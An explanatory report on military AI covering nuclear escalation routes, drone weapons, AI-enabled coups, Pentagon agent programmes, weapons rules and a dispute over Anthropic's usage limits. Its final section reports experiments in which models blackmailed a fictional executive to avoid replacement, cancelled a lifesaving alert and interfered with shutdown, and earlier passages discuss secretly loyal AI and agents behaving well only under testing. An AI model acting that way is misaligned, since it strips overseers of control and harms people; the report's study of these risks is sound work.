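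Perimeter may have reduced one risk of a mistaken war, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will happen even after his own death has less reason to launch at the first warning. He can wait to see whether five missiles on a screen are real. But once switched on, the system could mistake an accident for an attack, at a time when communications might be failing for other reasons.

### Six routes from AI to nuclear war

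Maas and colleagues consider nuclear weapons a much more likely route from military AI to a global catastrophe than swarms of drones. They describe six ways AI could contribute:

1. A government could let AI authorize launches, or choose targets after a launch order.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. A mistaken belief about what an enemy's AI can do might be enough.
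3. AI could fail in a supporting system, such as an electricity grid or the computers that deliver intelligence.
4. AI-generated disinformation could mislead leaders, and a third country might spread it to make two others fight.
5. Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command networks. A government could also mistake an attack on its ordinary military networks for an attack on its nuclear forces.
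6. Underwater drones could make nuclear submarines easier to find. A country might then hope to destroy its enemy's submarines in a first strike, or fear that the enemy was planning one.

They also found obstacles to the first route. Few governments seem interested in automating launch decisions, and American officials say that a human will always take part. Some researchers also doubt that armies could collect enough reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train the software. But these obstacles don't rule out the other five routes, which could contribute to a war that people formally decide to start. All six routes are hypothetical, and the chapter does not estimate how likely any of them is.

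### Cheap weapons that obey

Stuart Russell warns about machines with the wrong objectives, but he also argues that autonomous weapons could kill on a massive scale while doing exactly what their owners want. He calls small anti-personnel drones scalable weapons of mass destruction, because a buyer who can afford ten times as many can kill roughly ten times as many people without recruiting an army. A million such weapons need only somebody to launch them, whereas human soldiers need officers, food and a reason to fight, and some of them will refuse to massacre civilians.

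In 2020, the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that a drone attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He assumed that small drones cost $100 each and that half of them would each kill one person, so the attack would need 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. He doubled this to cover delivery.

Maas and colleagues compare that figure with the cost of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, not including the aircraft that carries it, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Drones would therefore probably be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They might still appeal to a government that could not obtain enriched uranium or plutonium.

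On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones. Maas and his co-authors doubted that anyone could soon buy so many, partly because a 2019 forecast had expected armies to buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has since pushed drone numbers past that forecast. Ukrainian officials say their country made more than two million drones in 2024, although most were small and needed a pilot.

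Their other objections have held up better. Very small drones have limited range and power and can carry little explosive, so an attacker trying to kill a million people would have to launch them near the victims. A terrorist group would struggle to prepare such an attack in secret, and most governments that could carry one out already have other ways to kill on that scale. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms could devastate a city but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They are less sure about drones that deliver chemical or biological weapons, or drones that a government uses for genocide against its own people.

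### Taking power without soldiers

Rulers who want to kill or imprison large numbers of their own people have always needed others to do it. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed machines that accepted commands from anyone with the right password would have carried out the order.

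Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with three cases in which the AI does what somebody intended. They worry that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Somebody who helps build military AI might also give it a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test and acts on that loyalty later. The leaders of an AI company or a government could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

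Weapons that recognize vehicles or people could replace the troops who fire on a crowd, but they could not run a ministry, collect taxes or negotiate with a hostile general. Replacing everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs would take general-purpose systems. But a plotter might not need to replace everyone, since many past coups have succeeded with a few loyal units while everyone else stood aside. A coup isn't in itself a catastrophe, but a ruler who no longer depended on soldiers would be harder to remove and could more easily order mass killings.

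### When automation saves lives

The Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley criticizes automatic mode but says such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly.

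People also make mistakes that a machine might avoid. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted his aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi, and fired at the Patriot battery it belonged to. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

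The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could cause less civilian harm because they do not panic or seek revenge, and can hold their fire even if they might be destroyed. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the Patriot's operators had not feared for their own lives. An unmanned battery could have waited the full minute, though the troops it was protecting would have borne some of the risk.

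If automated weapons made fewer mistakes than people, armies that refused to use them would kill more civilians. But average error rates don't show how likely it is that many errors will happen at once. If human crews made 36 wrong attacks a day and machines made 12, the machines would be safer on almost any ordinary day. However, thousands of machines with shared software might all make the same mistake at the same second, which separate human crews are very unlikely to do.

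### Why the remedies differ

AI risks with different causes need different remedies. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify these risks by whether they come mainly from people misusing a system, from the system's own misaligned behaviour, or from its interaction with others.

Engineers can make a faulty weapon safer by narrowing its targeting criteria, adding a second means of identification and testing it more realistically. After the loss of the Tornado, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its identification signal after take-off and that the cockpit warn of every kind of failure. Armies can also avoid running the same software on every unit, or install updates on a few units first, and weapons without aims will not resist any of these measures.

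Preventing a flash war requires rivals to cooperate, because even a perfectly tested weapon may react badly to an enemy's weapon. Rivals could agree to keep automated forces apart or set up a direct line for reporting accidents. Each side could also limit how many attacks its machines may make before a person approves more. In Defense One, Scharre noted that a software "kill switch" works only if communications survive and the system still responds to commands. Armies could design weapons to stop when they lose contact, but an enemy could then disable them by jamming their radios.

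Better testing does not stop a murderer or a dictator from using automated weapons, and more reliable weapons may even help them. Possible remedies are to restrict the sale of cheap anti-personnel weapons, require several people to authorize an attack, and divide control of military AI between institutions. If a misaligned agent launches the attack, the people in charge may all want to stop it. They need an off switch that the agent cannot disable, and they have to allow for the possibility that the agent behaves well only during testing.

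These remedies can conflict. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to refuse illegal orders so that it cannot help with a coup, but a system that can refuse orders is harder to control. One compromise is to let it refuse an order to attack but never an order to stop. But a plotter with the right password could still order the machines defending the government to stand down.

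## How close are general-purpose models to controlling weapons, and which rules apply?

An AI model can take part in an attack by analysing intelligence, proposing targets for an officer to approve, directing drones or other weapons, or firing weapons itself. By December 2026, the US military was using general-purpose models for analysis and in software that supports its strikes, and at least one company had shown an agent directing armed drones in a demonstration. There is no public evidence that a general-purpose model has attacked anyone in combat without a person's approval.

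Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States. China and Russia publish much less about what their forces use. The Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense the Department of War.

### From office work to target lists

Most military use of these models is ordinary staff work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees access to commercial models. It had 1.5 million users within six months, according to War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* also describes a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

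Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Danti says that American special operations planners used its AI agents in the exercise Trojan Footprint 26 to analyze satellite images, shipping data and news. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*, the agents compare sources and mark what is uncertain. Most of the people reporting these successes built the tools, but the uses are plausible and resemble what the same models do in offices.

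The first well-documented case of language models inside targeting software comes from the war with Iran in early 2026. Court filings in June disclosed that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had run within the Maven Smart System during the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

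That is a new target about every three minutes, day and night, for four days. The rate alone is not proof that officers were rushed, since many teams work at once and staff had probably prepared many targets before the war. It is also not enough to establish what Grok contributed, because a model can "support" a strike by summarizing reports or by ranking the targets.

The Pentagon also used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran, even after talks with the company about military uses collapsed, according to a CNBC report retold in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Newspapers earlier reported that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Language models are therefore already part of the kill chain, but outsiders cannot tell how much a model influenced any given strike.

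### The plan for agents in the kill chain

The Pentagon intends to go further. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it promised to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. It also treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, so its drafters knew that the agents might not do exactly what their operators wanted.

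The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Officials promised testing and said that people would keep authority over targeting decisions. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses. The term presumably means forecasting where targets will be or which ones will matter.

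As described, Agent Network proposes actions and a person decides. Davidovic argues that an agent's choice of evidence can explain a strike better than the officer's approval does, and that argument would apply directly to this system. But the public information comes from a launch announcement, which does not show that any commander has struck a target on the network's advice.

The Army is closer to letting AI agents act alone on computer networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that his agents help operate, defend and attack networks. A person still checks all their work, but staff are deciding task by task which checks to drop as the agents prove reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The same approach could gradually remove people from decisions about physical weapons, though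 a wrong command on a network is often easier to reverse than a missile launch.

### Drones that take orders in plain language

In January 2026 the Pentagon also announced a $100 million prize for software that lets a commander direct a drone swarm in ordinary words instead of through menus. The software would divide the order into tasks and pass them to drones from different manufacturers. Scout AI's Fury, the software in the California demonstration, works similarly.

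Suppose an officer says, "Stop any armour crossing the bridge before dawn." The model has to work out whether "stop" means block the bridge, disable the vehicles or destroy them, whether a fuel truck counts as armour, and what to do with vehicles already halfway across. The officer can correct its interpretation if the model first displays it as an area, a time limit, a list of target types and a permitted action. If the model sends orders straight to the drones instead, its interpretation determines who is attacked.

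A Pentagon contest for systems it wants to buy and a company's successful demonstration on one day don't show that ordinary units command swarms this way in war.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth's staff planned to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January.

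A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, with no mention of general-purpose models. Many of the drones will probably need a pilot or run narrow software, but a large force of connected drones would give an AI agent more weapons to direct.

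### Why commanders hand over decisions

Suppliers emphasize speed most as a reason to use AI agents. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) compare an army with agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They expect commanders to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". They wrote for Scale AI, which sells such systems, and the chess comparison works only if the extra moves are good. The War on the Rocks article, which favours commanding agents as subordinates, notes that one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds.

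An officer supervising many drones may not have time to check every request to attack. Suppose one officer supervises 30 drones, and each asks for permission to attack every ten minutes. The officer receives 180 requests an hour but can answer only 40 if each takes 90 seconds to check. The army can assign four more officers, leave most requests unanswered, or let software approve some of them. Software approval is the cheapest option, and a commander under attack may not have the extra officers.

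Jamming gives militaries a reason to automate decisions, because a drone that loses its link to its pilot must turn back, continue towards a target the pilot has already chosen, or select a target itself. But this is a stronger reason to use narrow software than a general-purpose model. A large model usually needs more computing power than a small drone can carry, so it would probably run at a headquarters or on a vehicle, and jamming would cut the drone off from the model as well as from the pilot.

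Rivalry makes each of these pressures harder to resist. Suppose two armies are both safer if each requires an officer's approval, but either gains by dropping the requirement alone and loses if only the other drops it. Each then has a reason to drop it whatever the other does. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, made a similar argument at the October conference where Eubank spoke. He said that "bad actors" might use the technology whatever rules the United States adopted, so fears should not keep the Army from fully embracing it. The argument is weaker if agents make so many mistakes that dropping approval brings no advantage.

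### What the congressional watchdog found

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. The GAO asked about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Most teams had at least begun to apply the guidelines. However, officials on four projects said the requirements did not fit their projects, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ.

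Six teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. That figure is harder to interpret, because a careful team should find some risks. Several projects were also at an early stage, and a rate based on ten chosen cases isn't a reliable estimate for the other 290.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office responsible for the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to share advice did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon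 agreed with the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage. However, officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization.

The guidelines come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the department had signalled that its staff should implement them, but that they did not have the force of a department instruction. Their recommendations include monitoring and clear responsibility, which matter for an agent whether or not it fires a weapon. Outside the Pentagon, the companies that make these models have made the most visible attempt to restrict their military use.

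### Anthropic's two limits

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to give up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

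Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. He also said that the military should make operational decisions, and that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" rather than particular operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

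The Pentagon feared that a private company's restrictions could endanger soldiers during an operation. It cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a case in which Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials warned of deaths if the model refused to cooperate in combat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's petition lists only two limits, so the two sides may be describing different versions of the terms.

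Talks collapsed just before the war with Iran. In early March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government had normally kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work. Anthropic has said the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

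The company challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority decided it does not require bad intent. Under that reading, Anthropic's training of the model could be enough to create the risk, even if the company could not access the model after delivery.

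The majority also found that failed contract negotiations, not Anthropic's speech, had led to the designation. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticizes this as inconsistent with the California findings. It points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also count as a risk.

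On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was apparently still pending in early December.

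Anthropic feared mistaken attacks and the Pentagon feared refusals, both cases of a model doing something its operator does not want. The courts did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, and neither ruling prohibits the Pentagon from giving another company's model control of one.

### What OpenAI allows

In national security principles published on 8 July 2026, OpenAI states that its work with the Pentagon involves no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and no use of it for "high-stakes automated decisions". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

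Because this limit uses the word "direct", it covers an agent that commands other weapons, even if the model is not inside the drone. It is less clear whether the limit applies when the drones are not themselves autonomous. If a model gave 50 ordinary drones coordinates to strike, the answer would depend on whether the model and the drones together form an autonomous weapon system.

The contract terms that OpenAI published in February were narrower, barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If that wording still governs the contract, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. That flexibility would help explain why officials accepted a restriction from OpenAI that sounds like the one they rejected from Anthropic.

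### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version was still current when the Congressional Research Service described it in March 2026, and no public revision is known. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment when they choose where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a human does not have to approve every attack, although many people assume the directive requires this.

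A US Defense Department directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

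The review also does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software for such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which to select. An agent that proposes targets therefore does not trigger the review, however persuasive its proposals are. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the Army's network-attacking agents either.

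### What the Red Cross wants and what Geneva agreed

The ICRC has proposed stricter international rules since 2021. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, but only with limits on their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which they operate. People would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

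The ban on unpredictable weapons could rule out most language models, since their makers cannot predict every output. A manufacturer might answer that the model can choose only from a short list of actions within a small area, so the weapon's effects would be predictable even if the model's reasoning was not.

Governments have not accepted these rules. At the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty, a step that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month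 before.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one government can block the result. A treaty would also bind only the states that join it. Negotiators may still settle important details during the two years, such as whether a "weapon" in the working characterization includes a separate agent that picks the targets.

### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

The clearest commitments concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress passed a law making it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order to use nuclear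 weapons.

None of these commitments is a treaty, and inspectors have no right to check them. Russia has not made a pledge like those of the other four governments. The commitments also cover the decision to launch much more than the information behind it. A president who makes the decision alone may still depend on a warning or forecast from an AI system.

That dependence could grow as armies connect their networks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that an American strategy for linking all the armed forces uses AI to help commanders interpret incoming information, and that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A promise to keep a human at the last step may therefore cover less of the process over time, though this doesn't mean that an AI can launch a missile.

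### An agent that carries no warhead

The table applies each rule to an agent that proposes a target to an officer, and to one that picks targets itself and sends ordinary drones to attack them.

| Rule | Agent proposes, officer approves each target | Agent picks targets and sends drones |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No senior review | Senior review, if the agent and the drones count as one weapon |
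| ICRC proposal | Outside the rules on autonomous weapons | A ban if the effects are unpredictable or the targets are people, otherwise limits |
| Geneva characterization | Outside it | Inside it, if the agent counts as part of the weapon, but not yet binding |
| Nuclear commitments | Advice is possible, but people must stay involved in critical steps | Human control of nuclear use, no effect on ordinary drones |
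| Anthropic's limit on weapons | No restriction | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's July principles | Probably no restriction | Forbidden, if the combination counts as autonomous |

Several of these answers depend on which parts count as the weapon. A manufacturer could describe each drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only the coordinates it receives. The agent's developer could call the agent a decision-support system because it carries no warhead. Each description is accurate for one part, but together the parts select and attack targets with no person choosing them. The sensible reading of Directive 3000.09 is that the combination is autonomous, because the directive defines both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by what an operator does, and an operator is a person. To apply that reading, officials would have to review the parts together.

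Approval of a plan is harder to classify, because the same written order could cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous attacks. Suppose a commander approves an order to destroy the air-defence vehicles in a valley, and over the next six hours the agent finds twelve vehicles and attacks them. If the commander had seen those twelve in a photograph and chosen them as a group, the drones would be semi-autonomous. If the commander chose only the category and the agent decided which objects belonged to it, the system would be autonomous under the Geneva chair's interpretation.

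Even if officials settled these boundaries, rules about selecting and attacking targets would leave out much of what could make an agent dangerous. An agent may decide where to send sensors, which reports to show, how to replace lost drones and how to shorten its record of a commander's instructions. It may also have access to the network people would use to switch it off. An agent could have all these powers while a person approved every target, because none of them involves making an attack.

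The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader than the directive. They require that people be able to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023, and that dozens of governments have endorsed, recommends similar safeguards for all military AI. Both documents cover drones and AI agents that propose targets, but they are much less specific than the directive. The GAO's findings also suggest that the Pentagon has too few people to make sure its teams apply these commitments.

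### The case that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and India have at various times argued against a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. An officer who launches a weapon without good reason to expect it can meet these requirements is already breaking the law. Many states must also review whether a new weapon is lawful before using it.

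This argument is stronger when applied to agents than supporters of a treaty sometimes admit. The duty to take precautions applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so it covers an officer who approves forty proposals an hour from a decision-support system. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover that officer. It might also restrict a defensive gun that saves a ship's crew, and armies that ignore existing law would probably ignore the treaty too.

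In a related argument against Anthropic, Pentagon officials say a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful use. Elected governments answer to voters in a way that companies do not, and an army could not plan an operation around a dozen suppliers with different terms. But this makes the content of the law more important, because terms that allow "all lawful uses" rule out only what the law prohibits.

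Critics reply that current law does not specify how much a person must understand about a proposal before approving it. Governments review their own weapons and usually keep the reviews secret, and some may not treat planning software as a weapon that needs review. It may also be hard to prove that an officer who relied on a respected system was reckless.

The law of war also deals mainly with harm to the people it protects. An agent that attacked only enemy tanks but ignored an order to stop could comply with the rules on choosing targets while its commanders lost control of the war. They would still be responsible for what it did, but that would not help them stop it. A technical requirement, such as an independent off switch, would add protection against this danger that the general duties lack.

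### Checking whether a rival complies

An agreement between rivals must also give each side reason to believe the other is keeping it. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory but don't speak for it, compare AI with the Soviet missiles banned by a 1987 treaty. One banned missile looked the same from outside as a permitted one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, without learning much else about the design.

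Nothing similar exists for an AI model. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Unlike an inspection with a neutron detector, a software inspection can also quickly become out of date. An inspector might confirm on Monday that a drone waits for a person's approval, and an engineer could remove that step on Tuesday without changing anything visible.

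The same paper notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also changes so quickly that negotiators could agree on limits for systems that armies have already replaced. The paper therefore calls for AI researchers to help lead arms control, mainly by defining the risks precisely and inventing ways to verify agreements.

Researchers cannot make governments want an agreement, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without accepting limits. For example, two governments could tell each other which kinds of decisions they never leave to an AI agent. Even without complete trust, an officer who saw a sudden attack would then have one more reason to ask whether it was a malfunction before firing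 back.

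## Do today's AI agents act against their instructions?

A commander would tell an agent controlling weapons what it may attack, where it may operate and when to stop. Those limits protect people only if the agent obeys them or something outside the agent enforces them. In experiments since 2025, AI agents have blackmailed fictional executives and interfered with their own shutdown. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' computers during tests.

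An agent may act against its instructions because it misread them or received contradictory ones. Training may have taught it to seek a passing score by any means, or the people running the test may have set it up wrongly. The agent may also have an aim of its own that lasts from one task to the next. This would be the most worrying explanation, because correcting the instructions or the test would not remove the aim.

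### The blackmail and the cancelled alarm

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model played an agent that could read and send email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, its instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the agent that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

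Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair for blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the building's systems sent an emergency alert that the agent could cancel. The agent had been told that cancelling was meant for false alarms and would keep rescuers away in a real emergency. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this scenario was even more contrived than the others.

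The researchers also tested goal conflicts and the threat of replacement separately. Some models misbehaved when their goal conflicted with the company's, even though nobody planned to replace them. Some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement by a model with the same goal. With neither a conflict nor a threat, harmful behaviour almost disappeared. An assigned goal can explain the first result but not the second, because the new model would have continued the same work. The models may have been protecting themselves, or imitating how threatened machines behave in the human writing they learned from.

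### The objection that the scenario invites the crime

Critics say that these stories strongly steer the model toward one response. The affair appears beside the shutdown plan, few harmless options look likely to work, and a model trained to continue text may supply the obvious ending. Lynch and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.

In their experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the explanation that it was merely completing an obvious piece of fiction, since it should then not have behaved so much better when it recognized the fiction. However, what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what caused its behaviour.

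*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, makes a broader criticism by comparing research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human qualities into their animals. Anthropic's announcement is open to some of this criticism. The passages from it used in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) attribute the harmful behaviour to deliberate reasoning instead of error, and compare the models to trusted employees who turn on their company. They also say that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

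The experiments show that models could choose to cause serious harm when it would serve a goal or avert a threat. They don't measure how likely an agent is to meet such a situation at work, so a 96% blackmail rate in one fictional scenario can't be used as the probability of betrayal in real use.

### Models that interfered with their shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit, designed a much less dramatic test. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave 13 models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

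Over more than 100,000 trials, the rate of interference differed greatly between models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered with the shutdown at least sometimes. The highest rate was 97%, even though the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere. Small changes in wording affected how often models interfered. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it appeared in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message, although developers usually intend the standing instructions to take priority.

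Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to reconcile an order to finish the problems with an order to allow the shutdown. When they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. This supports the explanation that those models had misread their instructions. Palisade tried clearer wording on a larger group of models and found that it reduced resistance, but some models still resisted.

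*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that most results for models other than the most resistant one could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance during a few maths problems shows that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that avoids shutdown to finish a set of maths problems might still stop when an operator gives it a clear order and a good reason.

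Palisade then moved the test to a physical robot in *Shutdown Resistance on Robots* (2026). Grok 4 controlled a four-legged robot that had to patrol a room, and a person could press a red button to shut it down. The model acted to keep the button from working in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

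The robot test resembles the earlier calculation about the cancelled mission, because the model had a task, could foresee that someone might end the task, and had tools that could prevent that.

### Newer models in the same kinds of test

Developers have since trained their models to behave better. In 2026 Anthropic reported that no Claude model released since Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, had committed blackmail in its version of the test. The company first suspected that the later stages of training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It now believes that the behaviour came from the text used in the first stage, and that the later stages failed to suppress it because they consisted mostly of chat without the tools an agent uses.

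This explanation fits the view that the blackmailing agent was a borrowed character. It also suggests that training can remove the behaviour in a familiar situation. But the blackmail test was well known by then, and a newer model may recognize it.

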